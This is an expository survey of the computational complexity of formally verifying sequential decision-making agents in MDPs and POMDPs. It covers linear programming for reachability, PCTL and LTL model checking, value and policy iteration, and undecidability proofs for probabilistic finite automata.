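# Computational limits on verifying sequential decision-making agents in MDPs and POMDPs

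## Markov decision processes, policies and the questions a verifier asks

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that acts step by step in an environment whose responses are partly random. At each step the agent sees the current state and picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each next state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent gets only an observation that depends on the state. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, trace POMDPs to a 1965 paper by Karl Johan Åström and list later uses, including robots with noisy sensors, treatment planning under an uncertain diagnosis, and dialogue systems that have to infer what a user wants.

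Verifying such an agent means establishing by computation, rather than by trial runs, that its behaviour in the model meets a stated requirement. For example, a delivery robot might be required to have a probability of at least 0.99 of reaching its charging point without ever entering the stairwell. Some verification questions take little computation to answer, even for large models. For others, the computation needed by every known method grows exponentially with the size of the model or the requirement, and for some no algorithm exists. The difficulty depends mostly on whether the agent sees the state, what the requirement is, and whether the verifier is given the agent's decision rule or must reason about all the rules it might follow.

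### States, policies and a three-cell corridor

An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for every state s and action a, a probability distribution T(s′ | s, a) over the next state s′. It often also has a reward function, which assigns a number R(s, a) to each action in each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A POMDP adds a finite set of observations and a rule that links them to states. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, let the observation be random and depend on the last action, while Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, attach one fixed observation to each state. The choice matters little for most complexity questions, because translating the first form into the second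 enlarges the model only polynomially.

Take a corridor of three cells in a row: left, goal, right. The agent can move east or west, a move into an outer wall leaves it where it is, and the run ends when it enters the goal. The left and right cells look alike. The agent starts in one of them, with probability 1/2 each, and nobody tells it which. If it could see its cell, the corridor would be an MDP with an obvious solution: east from the left cell, west from the right. As things stand it is a POMDP, and a rule that always answers the same observation with the same action will send the agent into the wall for ever from one of the two ends. (Kaelbling and colleagues use a corridor with four cells, three of them indistinguishable.)

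A policy, also called a strategy or scheduler, is the rule the agent uses to pick actions based on what it has seen. A deterministic policy picks a single action in each situation, while a randomised one picks according to probabilities. A memoryless policy uses only the current state or observation, but in general a policy may use the whole history. When the agent's goal in an MDP is to reach a target, some memoryless deterministic policy is always optimal. In a POMDP, the agent may do better by remembering its history, and no fixed amount of memory is enough to act optimally in every POMDP.

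A verifier needs something finite to work on, so much of the literature considers only finite-state controllers, which are policies whose memory takes finitely many values. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) defines such a controller by a finite set of memory nodes, an initial node, an action mapping (from node and observation to a distribution over actions) and a memory update (from node, observation and action to a distribution over the next node). A two-node controller for the corridor could move east in node 1 and switch to node 2, then move west in node 2 and switch back.

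Fixing a policy removes all choice from the model and leaves a purely random process, the induced Markov chain. For a finite-state controller, the chain's states are pairs of a model state and a memory node. Suppose each move in the corridor succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. With the two-node controller, (left, node 1) then leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and to (left, node 2) with probability 0.1, while (right, node 1) leads to the goal with probability 0.1 and to (right, node 2) with probability 0.9. If the controller itself randomises, its probabilities are multiplied by the model's. In an example from Junges and colleagues, the controller picks the action with probability 0.5, the environment moves to the new state with probability 0.6 and the memory stays the same with probability 0.5, so the transition has probability 0.5 · 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.15.

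### What the agent can infer

The belief is the probability distribution over hidden states, given everything the agent has observed and done. Bayes' rule updates it. If the agent holds belief b, takes action a and receives observation o, its new belief in state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b),

where O(o | s′, a) is the probability of the observation in the new state and the denominator is whatever makes the numbers add up to 1.

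In the noisy corridor, the agent starts with a belief of 1/2 left and 1/2 right. It moves east and does not see the goal. If it started in the left cell, the move must have failed, so left gets weight 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05. If it started in the right cell, a successful move east runs into the wall, so right gets weight 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.45. Dividing both weights by their sum, 0.5, gives a belief of 0.1 left and 0.9 right. Moving west now reaches the goal with probability 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82.

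Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that no further detail of the past would help the agent earn more reward. A POMDP therefore turns into an MDP whose states are beliefs, but there are infinitely many of them. In the corridor, each further eastward move without sight of the goal multiplies the odds of right against left by nine (9 to 1, then 81 to 1, then 729 to 1), so the belief never repeats. The belief support, the set of states with positive probability, is much coarser. In the corridor it stays {left, right} when there is noise, while without noise a single failed eastward move shrinks it to {right}. A model with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports, and several positive results depend on this number being finite.

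### Objectives, values and thresholds

A reachability objective requires the agent to eventually enter a target set of states, and a safety objective requires it never to enter a bad set. If a stairwell replaced the corridor's western wall, "reach the goal without falling down the stairs" would combine the two. The horizon is the number of steps over which the objective is evaluated. "Reach the goal within 10 steps" has a finite horizon, and plain reachability has an infinite one.

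Rewards allow further objectives, such as discounted reward and average reward. Discounted reward is the sum of a run's rewards after the reward at step t is multiplied by γ^(t−1), where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the second step counts for 0.9. Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret this sum as the expected total reward when the run stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. Under either interpretation, rewards far in the future count for little. Average reward is the long-run reward per step, so the beginning of a run has no weight. An agent that earned 1 for every step spent in the goal cell would lose nothing by arriving late.

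For any of these objectives, the value of a model is the supremum, over all policies, of the probability or expected reward achieved. The threshold problem is to decide whether the value is above a given number λ (the strict form) or at least λ (the non-strict form). The distinction matters because a supremum need not be attained. In the Tiger problem, a standard small POMDP, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agent may listen, with imperfect hearing, as often as it likes before opening one. Fijalkow and colleagues consider the version in which opening a door ends the run. In that version, listening more can bring the probability of choosing the safe door as close to 1 as desired, but no policy reaches exactly 1, so success is limit-sure but not almost-sure. The value is therefore at least 1, although no policy succeeds with probability at least 1. This mismatch cannot occur with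 a strict bound, because if the supremum exceeds λ, some policy also exceeds λ.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues use "verification" for checking that every policy meets a requirement and "synthesis" for finding one that does. The two are closely linked, since "every policy reaches the goal with probability at least 0.8" fails exactly when some policy reaches it with probability below 0.8 (the non-strict bound becomes strict). Someone certifying a trained agent usually only needs to know whether that one policy meets the requirement, and for a finite-state controller this depends only on the Markov chain it induces.

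All of these answers concern the model. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, state that provable guarantees apply to the model, not the actual system. They identify the need for the formal model to agree with earlier design assumptions as the most significant barrier to certification. For example, a correct proof about the noisy corridor is of little use if the real motors fail three times in ten instead of at the rate the model assumes.

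### Complexity classes and reductions

Complexity theory classifies decision problems. A decision problem is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions, each of which is called an instance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* uses worst-case running time as the standard measure, meaning the largest number of basic steps an algorithm needs on any instance of length n. Length is the number of symbols needed to write the instance down. A horizon of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write, so an algorithm that goes through the time steps one by one needs time exponential in the length of that number.

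| Class | What membership means | What a hardness proof for it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| P | Some algorithm answers every instance in polynomially many steps | (the usual standard for "feasible") |
| NP | Every yes-instance has a short certificate that a polynomial-time program can check | A polynomial-time algorithm, if P ≠ NP |
| coNP | Every no-instance has such a certificate | A polynomial-time algorithm, if P ≠ NP |
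| ETR | The instance translates efficiently into the question whether some polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution | A polynomial-time algorithm, if P ≠ NP |
| PSPACE | Polynomially much memory is enough, though the time may be exponential | A polynomial-time algorithm, if P ≠ PSPACE |
| EXPTIME | Time 2^p(n) is enough, for some polynomial p | A polynomial-time algorithm, with no further assumption |
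| 2EXPTIME | Time 2^(2^p(n)) is enough | Any singly exponential algorithm, with no further assumption |
| Undecidable | No algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time | Any algorithm |

Each class in the table down to 2EXPTIME contains the one above it, except coNP, which lies between P and PSPACE. P is known to differ from EXPTIME, and EXPTIME from 2EXPTIME, but no one has proved that P differs from NP or even from PSPACE. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) recounts how Gödel, Turing and Church showed in the 1930s that some mathematical problems are undecidable, contrary to Hilbert's belief that all were solvable.

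ETR, the existential theory of the reals, is the least familiar entry and arises when policies may randomise. In the noise-free corridor, suppose that entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and that a memoryless policy moves east with an unknown probability p. Its expected discounted rewards, x from the left cell and y from the right, satisfy x = p + γ(1 − p)x and y = (1 − p) + γpy. Deciding whether some such policy earns more than λ on average over the two starting cells means deciding whether real numbers x, y and p, with p between 0 and 1, satisfy these equations and (x + y)/2 > λ. The same p appears in both equations because the agent cannot tell the cells apart.

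Guessing a solution and checking it, as one would for a problem in NP, is difficult here because the solutions may be irrational. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, report that short certificates for such problems "remain elusive". They place ETR between NP and PSPACE and consider it unlikely, though not excluded, that ETR equals NP. *Some structural complexity results for ∃ℝ* (2025) still describes its exact position as wide open. Even comparing a sum of square roots of whole numbers with a whole number, a special case of ETR, is not known to lie in NP.

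Complexity theorists compare problems using reductions. A polynomial-time reduction from problem A to problem B is an efficient translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast method for B therefore gives a fast method for A, so if A is hard, B is too. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Schaefer and colleagues give an example that reduces formulas of propositional logic to ETR. The formula "(p or not q or r) and (not p or not r)" becomes the question whether real numbers p, q, r exist with (p = 1 or q = 0 or r = 1) and (p = 0 or r = 0). The same translation works for any formula of that kind, and deciding whether such formulas have a solution is NP-complete, so ETR is NP-hard. Undecidability proofs also use reductions, starting from a problem known to have no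 algorithm, but these reductions need not be fast.

Worst-case hardness results apply to families of problems, not single instances. For a single POMDP and threshold, the answer is either yes or no, so one of two trivial programs outputs it correctly. An undecidability theorem rules out a single method that works for all POMDPs. NP-hardness also does not imply that the instances of interest are slow to solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites propositional satisfiability, which is NP-complete in general but solvable in polynomial time on many inputs of practical interest. It also points out that an algorithm taking 2¹⁰⁰⁰ · n steps counts as polynomial, despite being impractical. However, its *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* state that worst-case complexity is often a more reliable guide than average-case complexity unless one makes fairly specific assumptions. A verifier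 of learned policies seldom has grounds for such assumptions, since nobody knows how to describe a typical trained policy mathematically.

### Three sizes

Calling a verification problem "polynomial" or "exponential" means little without saying which input the bound is measured in. The computation needed to verify a sequential agent depends on three inputs, and theorems that seem to conflict often just hold different inputs fixed.

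The size of the model is the number of states and transitions, plus the number of digits in the probabilities. The way the model is written down also matters for running time. A robot with 30 on-off features has about a billion states, so an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states can be exponential in the number of features.

The size of a requirement is usually the length of a formula in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a run unfolds. For MDPs and the full logic they describe, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a running time polynomial in the size of the model and doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For simple requirements such as reachability, the running time is linear in the formula's length. Since requirements tend to be short and models large, the doubly exponential bound is often less of a problem than it sounds.

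The size of the policy matters when the verifier checks a given policy or searches among policies of bounded memory. Checking a policy means building the induced Markov chain, which has at most one state for each pair of a model state and a memory node, so at most six for the two-node controller in the corridor. Searching is harder because every probability in the controller becomes an unknown. In the construction of Junges and colleagues, counting only the observation that the two end cells share, a one-node controller for the corridor has 1 unknown, a two-node controller 6, a three-node controller 15 and a ten-node controller 190. Junges and colleagues also write the memory bound k in unary, as k strokes, so that the input length grows with the controller. A neural network has no short list of memory nodes, so it is hard to say what its size should mean for these theorems.

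Complexity proofs place a family of questions in a complexity class, and undecidability proofs show that no algorithm answers every question in a family, such as whether the probability of reaching a target state in a POMDP exceeds a threshold. Decision procedures are algorithms proven to always stop with the right answer, often for a narrower family. Measurements of model-checking tools give time, memory use and error on particular benchmark models, so they are evidence about those instances rather than a whole family. Experiments on trained policies, including agents built on language models, also test whether anyone can write down a model and a policy in a form to which the proofs apply, which the proofs themselves don't address.

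## Complexity proofs for temporal-logic model checking of MDPs

In a fully observed MDP, a verifier can compute the highest probability with which any policy reaches a target in polynomial time. This probability is an upper bound for every policy, including a trained neural network acting in that MDP, so the verifier does not need to inspect the network. Model checkers reduce requirements in the temporal logics PCTL and LTL to this computation. The translation takes little computation for PCTL, but it can take doubly exponential time for LTL.

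### Reachability as a linear program

Suppose a robot has to get past a stairwell to its charger. It can dash, which gets it to the charger with probability 0.9 and sends it down the stairs with probability 0.1. It can also creep, which gets it to the charger with probability 0.38, sends it down the stairs with probability 0.02, and leaves it at the start with probability 0.6. The model has three states (start, charger, stairs), and the robot never leaves the last two.

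For any MDP, the verifier introduces an unknown x_s for each state s and solves this linear program:

minimise Σ_s x_s, subject to

x_s = 1 for every target state s,

x_s ≥ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · x_s′ for every other state s and every action a,

x_s ≥ 0 for every state s.

With the charger as the target, x_stairs drops to 0. Dashing gives x_start ≥ 0.9, and creeping gives x_start ≥ 0.38 + 0.6 · x_start, which simplifies to x_start ≥ 0.95. The smallest solution is 0.95, and the optimal policy creeps until it leaves the start state. A single creep succeeds much less often than a dash, but it rarely ends in a fall.

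The program works because any numbers x_s that satisfy the constraints are upper bounds on the probability that any policy reaches the target from state s. The probability of reaching the target within zero steps is 1 from target states and 0 from all others, so it is at most x_s. If the probability within k steps is at most x_s from every state s, then the probability within k + 1 steps is at most an average of these bounds over the next states, which the constraints keep at or below x_s. The argument also holds for policies with memory and randomisation. The true maximum probabilities satisfy the constraints too, since no first action can lead to more than the best achievable probability. They are therefore the smallest feasible numbers, and minimising the sum finds them.

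The linear program has one variable per state and one main inequality per state and action, so it can be solved in polynomial time. Any feasible solution also certifies an upper bound on the probability of reaching the target. If the stairs are the target, x_start = 0.1 satisfies both constraints, so no policy in this model falls with probability above 0.1. A separate checker can verify this in one pass over the transitions, however the value was found.

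A requirement such as "every policy reaches the charger with probability at least 0.8" concerns the minimum probability instead. The verifier reverses the inequalities and maximises the sum, but it must first search the model's graph for all states from which some policy can avoid the target with certainty, and fix their unknowns at 0. Suppose the robot could also wait, which leaves it at the start with probability 1. Waiting adds only the constraint x_start ≤ x_start, so without the search the program would return 0.9, although a robot that waits for ever reaches the charger with probability 0.

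Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), show that computing an optimal policy is P-complete for finite-horizon, discounted and average-cost MDPs. This means that these problems most likely have no highly parallel algorithm, one that becomes dramatically faster with more processors. They also show that parallel algorithms solve the deterministic versions of all three problems very fast. A simple logarithmic-memory reduction shows that reachability in MDPs is P-complete too. It turns each gate of a circuit made of AND and OR gates into a state. At an OR gate the agent picks which input to move to, and at an AND gate a fair coin picks. If the target consists of the inputs set to true, the agent can reach it with probability 1 exactly when the circuit outputs true, and evaluating such circuits is P-complete.

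### PCTL, one subformula at a time

A PCTL formula combines state labels, the connectives "not" and "and", and probability bounds on simple path conditions, which use operators such as X ("in the next step") and U ("until"). For example, P≥0.9 [ (P≤0.05 [X stairs]) U charger ] requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the robot reach the charger while passing only through states where the next step leads to the stairs with probability at most 0.05. Each bound must hold for every policy.

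The algorithm starts with the innermost subformulas and works outwards, computing for each one the set of states in which it holds:

- For a label, it reads off the states that carry it.
- For "not" and "and", it takes complements and intersections of sets it already has.
- For P[X φ], it adds up, for every state and action, the probabilities of moving into the set for φ, and compares the worst action with the bound.
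- For P[φ U ψ], it treats the ψ-states as the target and the states that satisfy neither formula as dead ends, and then solves the linear program for the minimum or the maximum, depending on the direction of the bound.

In the robot example (without waiting), the inner formula fails at the start because a dash leads to the stairs with probability 0.1. The start is therefore a dead end, and the whole formula fails there. If the inner bound is 0.1 instead of 0.05, the inner formula holds at the start. The worst policy then always dashes and reaches the charger with probability 0.9, so the whole formula holds.

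Checking each subformula requires solving at most one linear program, so the running time is linear in the length of the formula and polynomial in the size of the model. Step bounds are an exception, because checking "within k steps" takes k rounds of updates. Balaji, Pérez, Shirmohammadi and colleagues proved that computing an optimal policy for an n-step payoff is EXPTIME-complete when the input gives n in binary, a question that had been open since the 1987 paper.

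PCTL model checking evaluates each probability bound in a formula, inner or outer, over all policies separately. Deciding whether some single policy satisfies the whole formula is harder. Brázdil, Forejt and Kučera showed that this problem is EXPTIME-complete even when the only bounds are 0 and 1.

### LTL: automaton, product, end components

LTL lets temporal operators nest inside a single probability bound. With F for "eventually" and G for "always", GF charger requires the robot to return to its charger infinitely often, and G(call → F answer) requires an answer after every call. Whether a run satisfies such a formula can depend on the whole infinite run, so marking states is no longer enough.

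The standard algorithm first translates the formula into an automaton, a finite device that reads the labels of the run one step at a time and changes state accordingly. This is usually a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has pairs of state sets (A, R) and accepts a run if, for some pair, the run visits A infinitely often and R only finitely often.

The algorithm then forms the product of the MDP and the automaton, in which each state pairs a model state with an automaton state. A deterministic automaton has exactly one next state for each label it reads, so the product has the same probabilities as the MDP. A nondeterministic automaton may have several next states and accepts if at least one of its possible runs is accepting, which can give wrong results in the product. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot into the left or the right wing for good, and the requirement is "left for ever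 after the toss, or right for ever after the toss". This holds with probability 1. If the automaton has to commit to one alternative before the toss, the product gives a probability of only 1/2, because no policy can predict the toss.

The next step uses end components. An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which the agent can stay forever and reach every state from every other. In *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of a system trying to complete a task. A safe attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns the system to the beginning. The loop between the beginning and the attempt is not an end component, because each safe attempt leaves it with probability 0.3, so the probability of staying forever is 0. The end components are the success and failure states, where the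 system can stop.

Under any policy, the states and actions that a run repeats infinitely often form an end component with probability 1, so whether the automaton accepts depends only on that end component. For each pair (A, R), the algorithm deletes the states in R, finds the maximal end components of the rest and keeps those that contain a state from A. To find them, it splits the graph into strongly connected components, discards every action that might leave its component, and repeats this until nothing changes.

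The maximal probability of satisfying the formula is the maximal probability of reaching one of these accepting components, which the linear program computes. To find the minimal probability, the algorithm computes the maximal probability of satisfying the negated formula and subtracts it from 1. The optimal policy needs to remember only the current state of the automaton.

### Two exponentials

A formula of length n translates into a nondeterministic automaton with up to 2^O(n) states, and making that automaton deterministic can add another exponential. For example, a formula can require that a call comes in at some step and an alarm sounds exactly 20 steps later. A nondeterministic automaton needs 22 states for this, because it can pick the right call and count to 20. A deterministic one has to record whether a call came in at each of the last 20 steps, which takes 2^20 = 1,048,576 states.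 No two of these histories can share a state, because they differ at some step, and a single alarm exactly 20 steps after that step would satisfy the requirement in only one of them.

A formula can also refer to far more steps than it has symbols. Suppose each step carries an n-bit counter value and the alarm sounds only once. A formula of length proportional to n can then require that an earlier call came in at the same counter value as the alarm, by comparing the n bits one by one. A deterministic automaton must track whether a call has occurred at each of the 2^n values, which takes 2^(2^n) states. This is about 4.3 billion states for 5 bits, and for 10 bits the number has 309 digits.

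In *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (1995), Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved that deciding whether an LTL formula holds with probability 1 under every policy is 2EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can avoid doubly exponential time in general. Their algorithm takes time quadratic in the size of the model and doubly exponential in the size of the formula. For this question, the automaton can be nondeterministic at first, as long as it later becomes deterministic. In the coin example, the product gives the wrong probability, 1/2, but correctly shows that the probability is above zero.

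Courcoubetis and Yannakakis base their hardness proof on alternating Turing machines, in which one player tries to make the machine accept its input and another tries to make it reject. With 2^n memory cells, such machines solve exactly the problems in 2EXPTIME. Given a machine and an input of length n, they build an MDP and a formula whose sizes are proportional to n. The policy writes out the machine's memory cell by cell and makes the accepting player's moves, while chance makes the other player's moves. An n-bit counter lets the short formula check that the cells come in the right order.

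The policy might write false contents, so the MDP regularly picks a random cell by n coin flips, and the formula requires the policy to reproduce that cell's contents. A false entry therefore leads to a violation of the formula with positive probability. The formula also requires the game to restart infinitely often, so these chances of failure accumulate. If the machine rejects, every policy violates the formula with probability 1. If it accepts, some policy satisfies the formula with positive probability.

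The hardness proof needs both chance and a policy, which acts as the first player. A Markov chain has no policy, and the problem there is PSPACE-complete. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis solve it without automata by removing the temporal operators one at a time. For an innermost subformula such as φ U ψ, their method computes the probability q_u that the subformula holds from each state u. It then splits every state with 0 < q_u < 1 into two copies, one for runs on which the subformula holds and one for runs on which it fails. Suppose u moves to v or w with probability 1/2 each, and q_v = 0.8 and q_w = 0.2, so that q_u = 0.5. The "holds" copy of u then moves to the "holds" copy of v with probability 0.5 · 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8 and to that of w with probability 0.2. After the split, the subformula can be treated as an ordinary label. Each operator at most doubles the number of states, so the running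 time is only singly exponential in the length of the formula. The method does not work for an MDP because q_u depends on what the policy will do later.

*Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (Gaudel, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2013) gives the corresponding complexities for systems without probabilities. For LTL they are the same as for Markov chains, so by this measure probabilities alone do not increase the complexity. In the table, CTL is the non-probabilistic counterpart of PCTL.

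| Model | CTL or PCTL | LTL (holds on every run, or with probability 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities | Linear in model and formula | PSPACE-complete; time model · 2^formula |
| Markov chain | Polynomial in model, linear in formula | PSPACE-complete; time model · 2^O(formula) |
| MDP | Polynomial in model, linear in formula | 2EXPTIME-complete; time model² · 2^(2^O(formula)) |

The LTL bounds are polynomial in the size of the model because the automaton depends only on the formula. For a fixed formula, doubling the model doubles the product. The constant factor can still be enormous, since a model with 1,000 states and the automaton for the 20-step alarm give a product of up to a billion states.

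Most formulas do not reach the worst case, and many algorithms avoid determinisation where they can. *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (Hahn, Li et al., 2013) describes a method that starts with easily computed approximations of the deterministic automaton and refines them only in the parts of the product where they do not settle the answer. For an automaton with n states and k acceptance sets, this reduces the size bound from n^O(kn) to O(k · 3^n). The new bound is still exponential in n, which may itself be exponential in the length of the formula, as the hardness proof requires.

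### Models that are too large to write down

Even a polynomial bound is of little use if the model has too many states. A warehouse with 20 shelves, each full, half full, empty or blocked, has 4^20 states, about 1.1 × 10^12, and storing one 8-byte number for each takes nearly 9 terabytes. But a description that lists the 20 variables and how each action changes them fits on a page. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, which is called state explosion. Gaudel and colleagues call it the main problem for model checking, more serious than the complexity in the size of the formula.

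Complexity theorists distinguish explicit models, which list every state, from compact ones. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* (Rintanen, 2001) describes the usual compact form, in which each action has preconditions and effects on the state variables. For very succinct descriptions, *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk et al., 2000) proves that no algorithm can compute an optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of the input, even if it works on the description directly without writing out the states. This result does not depend on an unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP.

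Searching only for small policies lowers the complexity, but some versions of the problem still cannot be solved in polynomial time unless P = NP. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998) prove that some problems of testing and finding small plans are complete for NP^PP. Roughly, this class contains the problems solvable by guessing a plan and then checking whether more than half of all random outcomes lead to success. It contains NP, so its complete problems are NP-hard.

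Model checkers handle many large models with decision diagrams, graphs that represent a function of many variables while storing each repeated part only once. If the 20 shelves behave alike and independently, the diagram may be tiny. But its size depends heavily on the order in which it tests the variables, and Gaudel and colleagues note that the size can be exponential even for simple formulas.

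### Worst cases of value iteration and policy iteration

Most tools do not solve the linear program. Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues (2025), in *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes*, say value iteration is the most widely used method, because it needs only linear memory and works on decision diagrams. It starts with a value of 1 for target states and 0 for all others. In each round, it replaces every state's value with the best expected value of the next state that any action offers. For the robot's start state, this gives 0.9, 0.92, 0.932, 0.9392 and so on towards 0.95, and the error is multiplied by 0.6 each round.

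Convergence can be far slower. Suppose a Markov chain moves one state forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the first state. After 20 successes in a row, a final coin toss decides between the charger and the stairs. The probability of reaching the charger is 1/2, which can be found directly by solving linear equations for the 23 states. Getting 20 successes in a row takes about two million steps on average, and after a million rounds of value iteration the estimate for the first state is still only about 0.19. A program that stopped as soon as no estimate changed by more than a millionth would stop after 20 rounds and report 0. Chatterjee and colleagues state that value iteration needs a number of updates exponential in the number of states, even for Markov chains.

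Some variants also compute a second sequence that approaches the value from above, so that the gap between the two bounds the error. End components can prevent this second sequence from converging to the value. If the robot may wait, for example, an upper estimate of 1 for the start never decreases, because waiting always gives the same estimate. Merging each maximal end component into a single state beforehand solves this problem and takes less than quadratic time. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that these variants still take exponentially many updates in the worst case. Their own method guesses the values of a few well-chosen states and checks the guesses. For Markov chains, this reduces the number of updates to a bound whose exponent grows with the square root of the number of states.

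Policy iteration starts with some memoryless policy, solves linear equations for its value in every state, switches to actions that look better given these values, and repeats. If the robot's initial policy is to dash, its value is 0.9. Creeping once and then dashing would give 0.38 + 0.6 · 0.9 = 0.92, so the policy switches to creeping, which has value 0.95, and no further switch helps. Each round improves the policy, so no policy comes up twice. But an MDP with 30 states and two actions in each has about a billion memoryless policies, and improvement alone does not rule out going through a great many of them.

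Mei, Sun and Ye (2026), in *The Simple Strategy-Iteration Method is Strongly Polynomial for the Turn-Based Deterministic Forward Game*, review results on the number of rounds policy iteration takes. Melekopoglou and Condon, Fearnley and others constructed MDPs on which several variants take exponentially many rounds. But Ye proved that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for discounted reward with a fixed discount factor, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the rewards and probabilities have.

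The two results are compatible because bounds like Ye's grow with 1/(1 − γ), which is constant when γ is fixed but can be exponential in the number of digits of γ when γ is part of the input. For example, this factor is 10 for γ = 0.9 and a million for γ = 0.999999. Hollanders, Delvenne and Jungers showed that policy iteration can take exponentially many rounds when γ is part of the input. Post and Ye obtained a strongly polynomial bound for any discount factor, but only for MDPs without chance moves. Plain reachability has no discounting, which corresponds to γ = 1, where Ye's bound becomes infinite, so its polynomial-time guarantee comes from the linear program.

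## Undecidability proofs for probability thresholds under partial observation

The linear program for reachability relies on the agent seeing the state, so it fails when the state is hidden. No algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary POMDP, whether some policy reaches the target with probability above 1/2, or even compute the best probability to within 0.49. The proofs use POMDPs in which the agent observes nothing.

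### Words as policies

A probabilistic finite automaton (PFA) reads a word letter by letter and moves at random between finitely many states. Each letter σ has a matrix M_σ, which lists the probability of moving from each state to each other state. The automaton accepts a word with the probability that it ends in an accepting state. For the word σ₁σ₂…σ_m, this is

π · M_σ₁ · M_σ₂ ⋯ M_σm · f,

where the row π holds the starting probabilities and the column f has a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for every other state. The emptiness problem is to decide whether the automaton accepts any word with probability above a threshold λ. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, traces PFAs to Michael Rabin in 1963 and the first undecidability proof to Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda in 1969. Most of the literature wrongly credits that proof to a 1971 monograph by Azaria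 Paz.

Every PFA is a POMDP with a single observation, in which the letters are the actions. Since the agent always observes the same thing, a deterministic policy is just a word. Add a "stop" action that leads from accepting states to a target and from all other states to a dead end. Some policy then reaches the target with probability above λ exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above λ. Randomising does not help, because a randomised policy only achieves an average over words. *Probabilistic Automata over Infinite Words* (Baier, Bertrand and Größer, 2009) uses the same correspondence, treating an input word as a policy that induces a Markov chain whose states are pairs of an automaton state and a position in the word.

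The noisy corridor is nearly a PFA, since the agent learns only from the two end cells that it has not yet reached the goal. With the letters "east" and "west", the automaton accepts "east, west" with probability 0.91 and "east, east" with probability 0.59.

### A computation written out as a word

The clearest proof reduces the halting problem for two-counter machines to PFA emptiness. A two-counter machine has finitely many control states and two counters that hold non-negative integers. At each step, it changes each counter by at most 1 and enters a new control state, depending on its current control state and which counters are zero.

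Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that two-counter machines can simulate any Turing machine. Two stacks can replace a Turing machine's tape, and counters can store a stack's contents as the digits of a number. Two counters can then simulate many, because one can store the values a, b, c, d as the single number 2^a · 3^b · 5^c · 7^d. So no algorithm can decide whether a given two-counter machine, started with both counters at 0, ever halts.

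For each machine, the reduction builds a PFA that accepts some word with high probability exactly when the machine halts. The word spells out a claimed computation from start to finish. Each step consists of as many 0s as the left counter holds, as many 1s as the right counter holds, and the control state. For example, the word

q₀ 01q₁ 001q₂ #

claims that the counters went from (0, 0) to (1, 1) to (2, 1), after which the machine halted in state q₂.

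An automaton without randomness can check most of this. It can confirm that both counters start at 0, that the control states follow the machine's rules, and that the last state is a halting state. It cannot check that the last block has exactly one more 0 than the block before, because the counters may outgrow any fixed memory. The PFA uses coin tosses for this check.

This reduction comes from research on proof systems in which a verifier with very little memory questions an untrusted prover. Condon and Lipton replace the prover with the word in *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs* (2005), a manuscript of work they presented in 1989. They take the coin game from Rūsiņš Freivalds, who used a version of it in 1981.

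### Four coins

Suppose the automaton reads n letters a and then m letters b, and has to test whether n = m. It uses four fair coins and records only whether each has ever come up tails.

| Coin | Tosses | Probability of heads every time |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Two for each a | 2^(−2n) |
| Orange | Two for each b | 2^(−2m) |
| Blue | One for each letter | 2^(−(n+m)) |
| Green | One for each letter | 2^(−(n+m)) |

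Condon and Lipton call the two sides "double" (red and orange) and "sum" (blue and green). A side wins if at least one of its coins came up heads every time and neither of the other side's coins did. Otherwise there is no verdict.

The comparison is therefore between 2^(−2n) + 2^(−2m) and 2 · 2^(−(n+m)). The difference between them is (2^(−n) − 2^(−m))², which is zero when n = m and positive otherwise. For n = 3 and m = 4, the double side has 1/64 + 1/256 = 5/256 and the sum side has 2/128 = 4/256, a ratio of 1.25. (Adding the probabilities counts the case in which both of a side's coins succeed twice, but that case has the same probability on both sides.)

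The two sides win equally often when the counts are equal, and the double side has the advantage when they differ. The automaton checks that one count is exactly one higher than another by tossing the coins for one imaginary extra letter.

A test rarely produces a verdict. The probability is about 3.4 per cent when n = 3 and m = 4, and about 2^(−198) when both counts are 100.

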